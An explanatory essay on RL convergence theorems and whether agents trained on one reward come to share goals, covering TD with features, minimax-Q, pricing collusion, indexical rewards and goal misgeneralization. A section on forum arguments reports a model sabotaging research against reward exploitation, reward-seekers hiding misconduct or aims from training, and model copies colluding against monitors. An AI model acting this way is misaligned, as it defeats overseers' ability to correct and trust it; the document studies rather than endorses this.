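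Some standard methods lack a general convergence proof even when values are stored in a table. Monte Carlo methods, for example, run whole episodes and average the total rewards that followed each action. For the first-visit version, which counts only the first time an action occurs in each episode, Delattre and Fournier prove convergence to optimal values when the discount factor is below 1/2. Earlier proofs cover other special cases, such as worlds in which no optimal policy visits a state twice. Neither result covers the two-room world, because its discount factor is 0.9 and both agents' best policies visit one room for ever. Delattre and Fournier suspect that the limit of 1/2 is unnecessary, but they do not know how to remove it.

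### When features replace the table

A table is impractical when there are too many states to list. A common alternative is to describe each state by a few numbers, called features, and forecast the state's value as a weighted sum of them. The learner then adjusts the weights, so learning from one state also changes its forecasts for others.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) prove in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that TD learning converges with probability 1 when it estimates values as a weighted sum of features. For a finite world, the proof assumes that the policy can lead from any state to any other without a fixed repeating cycle, and that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. It also assumes that the step sizes meet the usual conditions, never increase and follow a schedule chosen in advance, and that the learner updates states as it reaches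 them while following the policy.

Applying one exact TD update to the limiting forecast, then replacing the result with the closest forecast that the features can express, gives back the limiting forecast. "Closest" means the smallest average squared error, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. A look-up table is the special case in which every state has its own feature. It can express any forecast, so the replacement changes nothing and the limit is the policy's true value.

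Give A a single feature φ that equals 1 in L and 2 in R, and let it follow the coin-flip policy. Its forecast is the weight w in L and 2w in R, so it can never express the correct answer of 5 and 5. The update to the weight is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\left[\,r + 0.9\,w\,\varphi(s') - w\,\varphi(s)\right]\varphi(s),$$

and w settles where the average push is zero. Under coin flips the average reward is 0.5, the average of φ is 1.5 and the average of φ² is 2.5. The next room doesn't depend on the present one, so the condition is

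$$0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.9 \times 1.5^2\, w - 2.5\,w = 0.75 - 0.475\,w = 0.$$

This gives w ≈ 1.58, so the forecast is about 1.58 in L and 3.16 in R. A learner with the same reward and policy that stores its forecasts in a table converges to 5 in both states.

TD(0) doesn't even converge to the best forecast that the feature allows, which is 3 and 6. That forecast has a root-mean-square error of about 1.58, compared with about 2.75 for TD(0)'s limit. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove that the limit's error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the best forecast's error, which is a factor of 10 here, and a footnote gives a sharper bound, a factor of about 2.3. Their theorem covers a family of methods, TD(λ), that look further ahead as λ rises from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 the limit is the best available forecast, so the choice of λ also affects what a learner converges to.

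Features can reverse a learner's ranking of the rooms. If the feature is 2 in L and 1 in R, the same calculation gives A a forecast of 3.16 in L and 1.58 in R. If A then makes one policy improvement using these forecasts, a step into R seems to be worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.58 = 2.42 and a step into L 0.9 × 3.16 = 2.84. A therefore goes to L and stays there, as B would, and collects no reward.

The original feature, 1 in L and 2 in R, misleads B in the same way. B's average reward under coin flips is also 0.5, so it also forecasts 1.58 for L and 3.16 for R, and one policy improvement step sends it to R. Both agents now follow the same policy, though their rewards are opposite. B goes to R only because it is mistaken about where its reward lies, and a table would correct that mistake, but an observer might take the shared policy for agreement.

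If B keeps evaluating and improving its policy with this feature, it leaves the mistaken policy but later returns to it, alternating between two policies forever. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem doesn't cover these policies, because they end up in one room, but with a single weight their limits are easy to calculate. In R, B earns nothing and its weight falls to 0, so a step into L looks better by 1 and B moves there. In L, it earns 1 at every step and its forecast for L rises to the correct 10, but the feature forces its forecast for R to 20, so B goes back. A, with the same feature, settles on R. The proof that policy iteration must stop depends on exact evaluation, which this feature makes impossible for B.

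### Where convergence fails

The condition that the learner updates states as the policy visits them is essential. Suppose A's policy is to go to R and stay there, the feature is again 1 in L and 2 in R, and the step size is 0.1. If A follows the policy, nearly all its updates come from R, and its forecasts settle at 5 for L and 10 for R. If a simulator instead makes A update from L and R in turn, the forecasts grow without limit. Each update from L raises the weight, because the forecast for R is always twice the forecast for L. The updates from R lower a large weight, but not by enough to offset this. After 100 rounds the forecasts are about 290 for L and 581 for R, although no policy can earn more than 10.

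Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a shorter conference paper, report that this danger exists for any fixed way of sampling states that differs from the policy's own, since there is always some world and some set of linear features for which TD(0) diverges. They also note that Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, had presented a counterexample with similar implications, which has become the standard citation for such failures. *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* lists simple MDPs on which Q-learning and SARSA, in their original form, fail to converge when an approximation replaces the table.

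With nonlinear approximations, TD learning can diverge even when it updates along the policy's own path. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy construct an example, but they call it somewhat contrived and leave open whether the same can happen with neural networks.

Q-learning with linear features has a further difficulty because its target changes with its estimates. In *The Projected Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning*, Meyn remarks that after four decades there is little theory on when it converges. Meyn proves that if the learner takes the action that looks best except for a little exploration, its estimates stay bounded and there is at least one point where they could settle. The proof left open whether there could be several such points.

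*Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) shows that there can be, even when the features can express the correct answer exactly. Its example has two states, two actions, a discount of 0.75, and costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. One of its two features is the true Q-function for those costs, and the other is the Q-function for different costs. A weight of 1 on the first and 0 on the second would give the correct answer.

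When the learner nearly always takes the action that looks best during training, it has two stable resting points. One is the optimal Q-function, and the other is close to the Q-function for the wrong costs. Mehta and Meyn ran the algorithm 500 times from the same starting weights, chosen so that about half the runs would approach each point. The runs also had the same costs, features and training rule, so only chance determined which point each run approached. Calculated from the published costs and transition probabilities, the expected discounted cost from the first state is about 6.56 for the policy at the wrong resting point and 2.92 for the optimal policy.

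The wrong answer can last because the two published sets of costs differ only for the two actions that the wrong policy avoids. A learner that has settled on this policy rarely tries those actions, so it gets little evidence against its estimates. When Mehta and Meyn made the learner act entirely at random during training, only the correct resting point remained. Random training doesn't solve the problem in general, though, because they also construct a single-feature case in which a fixed training policy leaves no resting point.

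When agents use features instead of a table, those that share a reward function may still learn different estimates and policies because of their features, their exploration or chance. The premise that one reward function governs all advanced agents therefore does less to repair the inference than it would with tabular Q-learning.

The reward function R, the transition probabilities and the discount factor are fixed in every row of the table below, including the rows with a guarantee.

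| Algorithm | What else stays fixed | What converges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration | Nothing | The policy, in finitely many steps | An optimal policy for R |
| Q-learning with a table | Nothing | The Q-table | Q* for R |
| TD(0) with a table | The policy | The value table | The value of that policy under R |
| SARSA with a table, exploration fades | The rule for exploring | The Q-table and the policy | Q* and an optimal policy for R |
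| SARSA with a table, rank-based exploration persists | The probability for each rank | The Q-table | The Q of the best policy for R that explores in that way |
| TD(0) with linear features | The policy and the features | The weights | A forecast that depends on R, the policy and the features |
| Q-learning with linear features | The features and the rule for exploring | Nothing in general | None guaranteed, and sometimes one of several |

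## Several agents learning at once: opposed rewards and self-referring rewards

The theorems so far describe one learner in a world that does not learn. A and B have also been in separate copies of the two rooms, so neither could affect the other. Learning together does not necessarily give agents shared values, even though each has to adapt to what the others do. One of the best known theorems about several learners guarantees convergence for two agents with exactly opposed rewards.

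### Minimax-Q

*Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) replaced the MDP with a Markov game, in which each player has its own actions and reward function, and the players' actions together determine what happens next. The paper dealt only with two-player zero-sum games. One player's gain in these games is always the other's loss, so a single reward function describes both players, with one trying to maximise it and the other to minimise it.

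In such a game, the value of an action depends on what the opponent does at the same moment. Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, therefore keeps an entry for every combination of a state s, the learner's own action a and the opponent's action o. After each step, the learner sees both actions, the reward r and the next state s′, and makes the update

$$Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma V(s')\right], \qquad V(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{o}\,\sum_{a} \pi(a)\,Q(s,a,o).$$

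Minimax-Q differs from ordinary Q-learning only in how it computes V, for which Q-learning would use the highest entry for the next state. Minimax-Q finds the mixture π, a set of probabilities for choosing each action, that does best against the opponent's most damaging reply, and uses that worst-case value as V. It considers mixtures because an opponent can exploit a predictable player. In rock, paper, scissors, any fixed choice loses to some reply, but a player who picks each option at random with equal probability breaks even on average against everyone.

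In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that he could not prove in 1994 that minimax-Q converges, and only later worked out the conditions with Csaba Szepesvári. *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) extended the main convergence results for MDPs to a wider class of problems that includes two-player games. The journal version, *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1999), contains a theorem that a learner updating one entry at a time converges if full sweeps of the table converge, which is easier to check.

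Full sweeps of minimax-Q converge by the same contraction argument as full sweeps of Q-learning. Minimax-Q uses the best worst-case value where Q-learning uses the highest entry, and between two tables, either quantity differs by at most the largest difference between corresponding entries.

### Matching pennies in the two rooms

A and B now share one copy of the two-room world and control the same cart. At each step, each agent shows heads or tails. If the coins match, the cart ends the step in R, and if they differ, it ends in L. A still gets a reward of 1 when the cart ends in R, and B when it ends in L, but each now gets −1 otherwise, so their rewards always sum to zero. This game is called matching pennies. The cart's present position has no effect on later steps, so each agent needs only four entries, one for each pair of coins.

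Suppose A shows heads with probability p. Its average reward is 2p − 1 if B shows heads and 1 − 2p if B shows tails. One of these is negative unless p is 1/2, when both are 0. A therefore maximizes its worst-case average reward, at 0, by showing each side half the time. The same is true of B.

Littman's published version of the algorithm starts every entry at 1. If both agents start this way and then update their tables in full sweeps, with the usual discount of 0.9, the tables change as follows.

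| Sweeps | A: coins match | A: coins differ | B: coins match | B: coins differ | V for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.81 | −0.19 | −0.19 | 1.81 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1.35 | −0.65 | −0.65 | 1.35 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.00003 | −0.99997 | −0.99997 | 1.00003 | 0.00003 |
| Limit | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

At the start, both agents forecast a gain of 1, but they cannot both be right because their gains sum to zero. Learning corrects this mistake, and in the limit every entry in B's table is the negative of A's entry for the same pair of coins, so either agent could compute the other's table from its own.

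A and B disagree about where the cart should go, because the game was set up that way, even though they have all the usual outward signs of agreement. Both show heads half the time, both value the game at 0, and neither has any false belief about it. The proof applies to them because their rewards are opposed. A theorem that guarantees convergence for such a pair cannot show that learners who converge together come to want the same thing.

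Littman also tested the algorithm on a simple soccer game played on a four-by-five grid. Each player could move in four directions or stand still, and a goal was worth one point. He trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, for a million steps each. He then froze each policy and trained a new opponent to beat it. The minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5% of their games against these challengers, while the Q-learning policies won none. A fully converged minimax-Q policy should break even, so a million steps were not enough for convergence. Q-learning did worse because it learns a policy without randomness, and every predictable attack in this game has a perfect defence.

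### Games in which learning may not settle

Minimax-Q can ignore changes in its opponent because it always optimizes for the worst case. That makes sense when the opponent gains from the learner's losses, but in most games the players' interests are partly opposed and partly shared. Littman says in his retrospective that such games turned out to be extremely subtle, and he doubts whether they have a meaningful general solution.

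The simplest approach is to let each agent run ordinary Q-learning and treat the others as part of its surroundings. This breaks a condition of Watkins and Dayan's theorem, that the average reward for an action in a given state stays the same. In matching pennies, if B shows heads 70% of the time, A earns 0.4 on average by showing heads. If B learns from its losses and cuts this to 30%, the same action earns A −0.4 on average. A is then trying to estimate a value that changes as B learns. If each agent gave its best reply to the other's last coin, they would cycle through the four pairs of coins forever.

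*Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (2017) lists only two kinds of game in which independent Q-learners like these have been proved to converge to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. These are two-player zero-sum games and two-player partnership games, in which the players' payoffs rise and fall together. Since the same algorithm converges whether the players' aims are opposed or shared, we can't tell from convergence alone which they were.

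Later results cover more players by making them explore more. In smooth Q-learning, an agent takes actions with higher estimated rewards more often, but never ignores the others entirely. An exploration rate T sets how even the choice is: near zero, the agent almost always takes the action that looks best, and with a very large T it acts almost at random. The natural resting point is a quantal response equilibrium, in which every agent k chooses its action i with probability

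$$x_{ki} = \frac{\exp(r_{ki}/T_k)}{\sum_j \exp(r_{kj}/T_k)},$$

where r is the average reward for each action, given how the other agents are choosing theirs.

Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, prove that smooth Q-learning reaches a unique equilibrium of this kind in any game with N players if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

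$$T_k > \delta\,(N-1).$$

Here δ is the most that one agent's change of action can alter another agent's reward for a given action. The theorem applies to a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm, in games without changing states. Below the threshold, learning may converge, cycle or become chaotic. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports simulations of the algorithm itself in several games among networks of players. With more exploration, learning also reached an equilibrium from every starting point in these simulations.

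In matching pennies, one agent's coin can change the other's reward from 1 to −1, so δ is 2 and the general condition requires an exploration rate T above 2. But *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) proves that any positive exploration rate is enough to reach the unique equilibrium in a broad class of zero-sum games, including those played on networks.

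Heavy exploration produces a unique equilibrium by making rewards matter less, so this equilibrium is not the kind of shared end point that the inference requires. Suppose two agents each choose one of two rooms, and both get 1 if they choose the same room and 0 otherwise. Here δ is 1, so the theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium when T is above 1. In that equilibrium each agent picks a room at random, and they meet only half the time, even though their rewards are identical. With T at 0.2, there are two stable equilibria, one for each room, and in both the agents meet about 99% of the time. Which one they reach depends on where they start.

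Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, point out that the 2023 condition may require extremely high exploration rates when there are many players, and derive other conditions for games on networks. If 100 agents have rewards between 0 and 1, and any one of them can change another's reward by the full 1, the 2023 condition requires T above 99. An agent exploring at that rate takes its best action at most about 1% more often than its worst. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras also show that agents that never settle can sometimes earn more total reward than they would at the equilibrium.

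### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Independent learners without a guarantee of convergence may still settle in practice, and their settled behavior can look like a common purpose. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning programs set prices in simulated markets. In the main version, two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. Each period, each seller picks one of 15 prices, knowing only the prices both charged in the period before. Its reward is its own profit, margin times quantity sold, with future profits discounted by 0.95 per period. The sellers explore at random, but less and less over time. They can't communicate and aren't programmed to cooperate.

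Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration. They counted a session as converged once each seller's best action after every possible pair of prices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions converged. With middling settings, this took about 850,000 periods on average. They measured profits on a scale from 0%, the profit from ordinary competition, to 100%, the profit if the two sellers acted as a monopoly. Average profits were between 70% and 90%.

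Sellers might charge high prices only because they have learned poorly and haven't noticed that a lower price would earn more. To check for this, Calvano and colleagues worked out each seller's best reply to the other's final strategy. At one setting with more exploration, both sellers played a best reply in about half the sessions, and on average they gave up only 0.2% of the profit available to them. If one seller cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

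The demand formula in the study shows why punishment works. The profits below, calculated from it, are for a single period.

| Prices | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Seller 1 cuts its price to 1.67, seller 2 stays at 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

When both sellers charge the monopoly price, seller 1 can gain about 0.07 by undercutting seller 2, which then loses about 0.14. Seller 1's reward does not include that loss. Seller 1 keeps its price up only because one period of competitive pricing afterwards would cost it about 0.11, more than it would gain by undercutting.

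High prices in the experiments depended on how much each seller weighted its own future profit, which should not happen if the sellers had come to value each other's profit. When Calvano and colleagues trained sellers with a discount factor of 0.35, the average profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and about 12% could have come from the limited choice of prices alone. At even lower discount factors the gain rose slightly again, which they attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning. Sellers with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish anyone, also ended up close to competitive prices.

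*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) finds a similar pattern when demand fluctuates and sellers can observe it. Q-learners still earned more than they would have under competition. But as the discount factor fell, they gave up high prices in booms while keeping prices fairly high in downturns, and at even lower discount factors they charged competitive prices in both.

The sellers don't reliably settle on the same price. At the setting with more exploration, only 28% of sessions ended with both charging the same constant price. The others ended with unequal prices, repeating cycles or both. In *Deep Learning to Collude*, Possnig shows mathematically that a broad class of independent learners can settle only on equilibria that are stable under the learning process. Which equilibria are stable depends on the market and the algorithm. The sellers have coordinated their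 behaviour at their customers' expense, but each still has the objective it started with, which is to maximise its own profit.

### One rule, two aims

A defender of the inference could reply that these agents had different rewards from the start. A and B were rewarded for different rooms, and each seller was rewarded for its own profit. If developers gave every advanced agent the same reward function, the agents might have nothing to disagree about.

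Whether that follows depends on what counts as the same reward function. Imagine two agents, again called A and B, with a single cup of coffee between them. Both run the rule "1 if I drink the coffee, 0 otherwise". The program is the same to the last character, but the word "I" refers to A when A runs it and to B when B runs it. A rule like this is an **indexical reward**. In symbols, the rule is a function ρ(i, w) of an agent i and a state of the world w, and it ranks no states until something fills in the first argument:

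$$U_A(w) = \rho(A, w), \qquad U_B(w) = \rho(B, w).$$

These are two different utility functions (rules that give each state of the world a number). The table compares them with the rule "1 if anyone drinks the coffee", which does not refer to the agent whose utility function it is.

| State of the world | "If I drink it": A | "If I drink it": B | "If anyone drinks it": A | "If anyone drinks it": B |
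|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drinks the coffee | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B drinks the coffee | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody drinks it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, A prefers the first state and B the second. If one of them is sure to get the cup, their rewards always sum to 1. Subtracting a half from each reward leaves both agents' preferences unchanged and gives a zero-sum game like matching pennies. Even the original A and B could have shared one rule, "1 for each step that ends in my own room", with R as A's room and L as B's.

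Tabular Q-learners with the same rewards and the same transitions reach the same limit, but this does not prevent conflict between agents whose rewards refer to themselves. Suppose one new cup of coffee arrives every morning and each agent describes the world from its own point of view. With a discount of 0.9, each forecasts 10 for "I drink the coffee every morning" and 0 for "the other agent drinks it every morning". Their tables can match in every entry, as the theorem predicts. But the entry worth 10 means that A drinks the coffee in A's table and that B drinks it in B's, and these outcomes cannot both happen.

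Two copies of the same agent can also have opposed rewards. Suppose a program's goal is to gain resources for itself, and two copies of it run in a world with 100 units to share. If the first copy controls 60 units and the second 40, moving ten units from the first to the second leaves the first further from its goal and the second closer. Each copy has a reason to take the other's units, even though both have the same code, training and abilities.

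The rule "1 if anyone drinks the coffee" creates a **common-reward game**, in which every agent receives the same reward. The game about meeting in the same room was another example. Agents with a common reward rank all states of the world alike, and none can gain at another's expense. They may still fail to coordinate, as the meeting game showed, so some designers make networked learners average their estimates with their neighbours'. But the agents agree fully on what to aim for before any learning takes place, because the designer chose to give them all the same reward.

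### What "trained on the same reward" leaves open

The phrase "trained on the same reward" can describe two arrangements. Developers could use one scoring program to score each agent's work separately, or they could score the agents' joint result and give every agent that score. We therefore can't tell from the phrase alone whether one agent gains when another does well.

The forum post *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* describes a realistic case in which several instances of one model work together on a shared codebase during training. The post predicts that developers will score each subtask separately, because the score for a whole project gives little information about which actions were good. Under this scoring, an instance that stops to help another loses reward, even though both are the same model and are scored by the same rule.

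The post discusses how broad a notion of "self" such training would produce in a system that wants reward for its own sake. This desire for reward is an assumption, since the system may learn a different goal. A narrow reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current training episode. A broader one might care about the reward of every model with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Scoring subtasks separately favours the narrow version, since concern for other episodes reduces reward in the current one. Asking a model to report honestly on its conduct in an earlier episode would also favour the narrow version, because a broad reward-seeker would have an incentive to hide misconduct.

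There are also reasons to expect the broad version. The text that models first learn from usually refers to an AI system by a single name, and developers often train a consistent character across all its instances. A model may therefore begin reinforcement learning with a concept of itself that already includes its copies. It could also learn to hide its broader aims so that training does not remove them. For near-future reward-seekers, the post tentatively gives 55% to the narrow kind and 45% to the broad kinds, including 25 percentage points for those that would hide their aims in this way.

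In a comment on the same forum, Meinke argues more directly against expecting indexical goals. He suggests that early training on text may favour goals about something in the real world over goals about the present episode. As mild evidence, he cites an experiment with a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its scoring. The model sabotaged research meant to prevent such exploitation, apparently so that future instances of itself could get reward easily. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* cites similar behaviour but calls the evidence weak, because researchers had built the model involved specifically to exploit its scoring.

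Meinke's second argument is about how developers now train agents for long tasks. An agent may hand parts of a task to copies of itself, or continue from a summary when its working memory fills up, and it does better if it treats those other instances as itself. He accepts that training agents against each other could push them towards indexical goals, but believes that developers currently do much more cooperative training.

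If Meinke is right, copies of one model may be allies, which matters to anyone who relies on one copy to monitor another. The inference, however, is about agents from different developers. A model that cares about reward for all its own instances has replaced "I" with "we" in its goal, but the goal still refers to whoever holds it. If two companies each build a group of copies that want the coffee for their own members, and there is only one cup, the groups' rankings are opposed just as A's and B's were. The conflict would disappear only if both companies' models acquired the same goal and it referred to neither group, such as that somebody drinks the coffee.

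## One reward in training, different goals learned

If all developers agreed on one reward that refers to no particular agent, and every learner converged perfectly, their agents would do equally well in every situation that training covered. The agents could still want different things, because several goals can fit the same rewards. These differences may not show until conditions change from those in training.

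### The rewired rooms

A is again alone in the two-room world, with a reward of 1 for each step that ends in R and two buttons, "stay" and "switch". At least two goals fit A's rewards. The **room goal** is to end each step in R. The **button goal** is to press "switch" in L and "stay" in R, wherever that leads. The same steps satisfy both goals, so a learner rewarded for one receives the same rewards as a learner rewarded for the other, and both converge to the same Q-table.

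Now someone rewires the buttons, so that "stay" moves the agent to the other room and "switch" leaves it where it is.

| Step | Wiring that allows it | Reward under the room goal | Reward under the button goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press "stay" in L, end in L | Old | 0 | 0 |
| Press "switch" in L, end in R | Old | 1 | 1 |
| Press "stay" in R, end in R | Old | 1 | 1 |
| Press "switch" in R, end in L | Old | 0 | 0 |
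| Press "stay" in L, end in R | New | 1 | 0 |
| Press "switch" in L, end in L | New | 0 | 1 |
| Press "stay" in R, end in L | New | 0 | 1 |
| Press "switch" in R, end in R | New | 1 | 0 |

The two goals agree on every step that the old wiring allows and on none that the new wiring allows. An agent that has the room goal and knows the new wiring goes to R and stays there. An agent with the button goal ends up in L and stays there, pressing "switch" forever.

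A tabular learner that has stopped learning acts as if it had the button goal. Its table ranks the buttons in each room but holds no information about where they lead, so after the rewiring it settles in L and earns nothing under the room reward. A planner that prefers R and uses a map of the wiring would go to R once it had the new map. An observer could not tell the two systems apart by their behavior on the old wiring.

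The outcome is different if A is still learning and still gets a reward of 1 for each step that ends in R. The rewired world is a new MDP, so the Q-learning theorem applies again, with A's old table as the starting estimates. A's table converges to the one B reached on the old wiring, but A now uses it to get to R.

With exact updates, one sweep corrects A's table, as it did after the switch to B's rewards. But if the step sizes shrink slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, an agent trained for a million rounds on the old wiring would need about a million more to reverse its ranking of the buttons.

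A defender of the inference can therefore correctly say that endless training would bring A back to R, but this is only because someone keeps rewarding A for settling in R. If the trainers had intended the button goal all along, further training would reinforce A's habit of settling in L. Two developers could have given the same rewards so far and still train their agents towards opposite rooms from then on.

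### Rewards that training cannot tell apart

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions would fit an observer's data about an agent, even if the observer had unlimited data of that kind. This answers a version of the question of how much two reward functions can differ without changing what an agent learns.

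Even the complete table Q\* fixes only the average reward for each action in each state, as the earlier rearrangement of the Bellman equation showed. If an action can lead to several next states, Q\* doesn't determine the reward for each one. It also doesn't limit the reward for a step that is impossible in the environment. The last four rows of the table above are steps of this kind, so A's training on the old wiring is compatible with any rewards there.

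Skalse and colleagues prove a general theorem about moving a reward function to a new world with different laws of movement. Any average reward can be chosen for each state and action where the laws differ, and some reward function will give exactly those averages in the new world while matching the original in training. In the rewired rooms, the laws differ for every button in both rooms, so A's training fits a reward for settling in R, a reward for settling in L, and a reward for pressing "stay" over and over.

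Skalse and colleagues point out that the theorem depends on letting the reward vary with where a step ends. If rewards could depend only on the current room and the button, the button goal would be the only candidate under the old wiring, because the restriction rules out the goal most people would have in mind.

An observer who sees only the agent's choices learns less than one who sees its table. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a way of changing a reward function without changing the best policy, now called **potential shaping**. It starts from a potential Φ, which is any function that gives a number to each state, and adds a term to the reward for every step:

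$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Set Φ to 5 in L and 0 in R, with the buttons wired as they were at first.

| Step | A's reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in L | 0 | −0.5 |
| Switch from L to R | 1 | −4 |
| Stay in R | 1 | 1 |
| Switch from R to L | 0 | 4.5 |

Someone who read the shaped rewards one step at a time would guess that the agent wants to be in L. The largest reward is for going there and the largest penalty is for leaving. Yet the best policy is still to make for R and remain there, because the added terms cancel along any path. What a step adds for reaching a state, the next step takes away for starting from it, and over an endless run only the first term survives:

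$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on where the agent starts. Each entry of Q\* decreases by the potential of its state, so the entries for L fall from 10 and 9 to 5 and 4, and the order of the actions stays the same.

Extra rewards that lack this form can lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the 1999 paper, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the reward on each lap. A potential-based reward would have penalised it whenever it moved away from the goal.

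The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also states a converse. Unless one knows more about the MDP, any change to the reward other than potential shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may make the agent's new best policy a poor one for the original task.

In a single known world, many more reward functions share a best policy. Skalse and colleagues' characterisation shows how to construct them. One chooses any value for each state, sets the average rewards so that the desired actions achieve those values exactly, and makes every other action fall short by any positive amount. In the two rooms, values of 3 for L and 7 for R, with shortfalls of 2 for staying in L and 50 for switching to L, give rewards of −3.3 for switching to R, −1.7 for staying in L, 0.7 for staying in R and −45.7 for switching to L. These rewards are very different from A's 1s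 and 0s, but an agent that maximises them behaves exactly as A does.

Some of this variety helps the defender of the inference. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as a learner with the original rewards whose starting table includes the potential. In the example, an A-agent with shaped rewards that starts from zeros makes the same updates as an ordinary A-agent that starts with 5 in both entries for L. Differences in starting tables fade, so rewards that differ only by a potential produce no lasting difference in behaviour. A and B differ by more than a potential, and so do the room goal and the button goal on the new wiring.

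Skalse and colleagues suggest that combining data from several worlds can reduce the ambiguity. If A trained on both wirings and could see which one it was on, its rewards would cover all eight rows of the table, and the button goal would no longer fit them.

### A coin that was always on the right

These theorems describe which goals the data leave open. Experiments are needed to find out which of those goals a neural network learns, and some of the earliest used a simple video game called CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2018) introduced the game, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a single coin at the far right, the only source of reward. Cobbe and colleagues designed it to be easy enough for existing algorithms to learn a near-optimal policy for all its levels, given enough training.

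Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game to test what such an agent had learned to pursue. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, where the only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. When they then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

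Langosco and colleagues use the term **goal misgeneralization** for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the reward that trained it. They take a capable agent's goal to be the reward function that best explains its behaviour, so their experiments do not depend on the network containing anything like a wish.

An agent that runs to the right will often hit a coin by accident, so the raw success rate is a poor measure of how completely the agents ignored the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that only ran and jumped to the right at random. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small lead may come from its skill at avoiding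 monsters and lava. In one of their examples, it jumps against the right-hand wall for ever with the coin in plain view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues also investigated what the agent had learned to pursue instead of the coin. In their network, an **actor** chose the moves and a **critic** estimated the value function, and both learned from the same rewards. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

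One part of the network had learned to predict reward at the wall and the other had learned to move right, although both were trained on the same reward. Neither mistake lowered the agent's reward on the training levels.

In another experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the maze instead contained a yellow gem and a red line, they went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Their rewards in training had not favoured colour over shape. In a third game, agents earned reward by opening chests with keys, and trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys, including those they didn't need.

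Langosco and colleagues report that these results were consistent across several training runs with different random starting points. A defender of the inference could cite this as a kind of convergence across agents, but the agents shared a network design, an algorithm and a set of levels, and they converged on something nobody had rewarded for its own sake. Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels was enough to make agents go for the coin far more often.

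### When training does pin the goal down

Researchers have since mostly studied how much variety training needs. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues reproduced the CoinRun result, then found that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. In Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where the target was originally cheese in the top right corner, the agent still headed for the corner until the cheese's position varied over a fairly large area during training.

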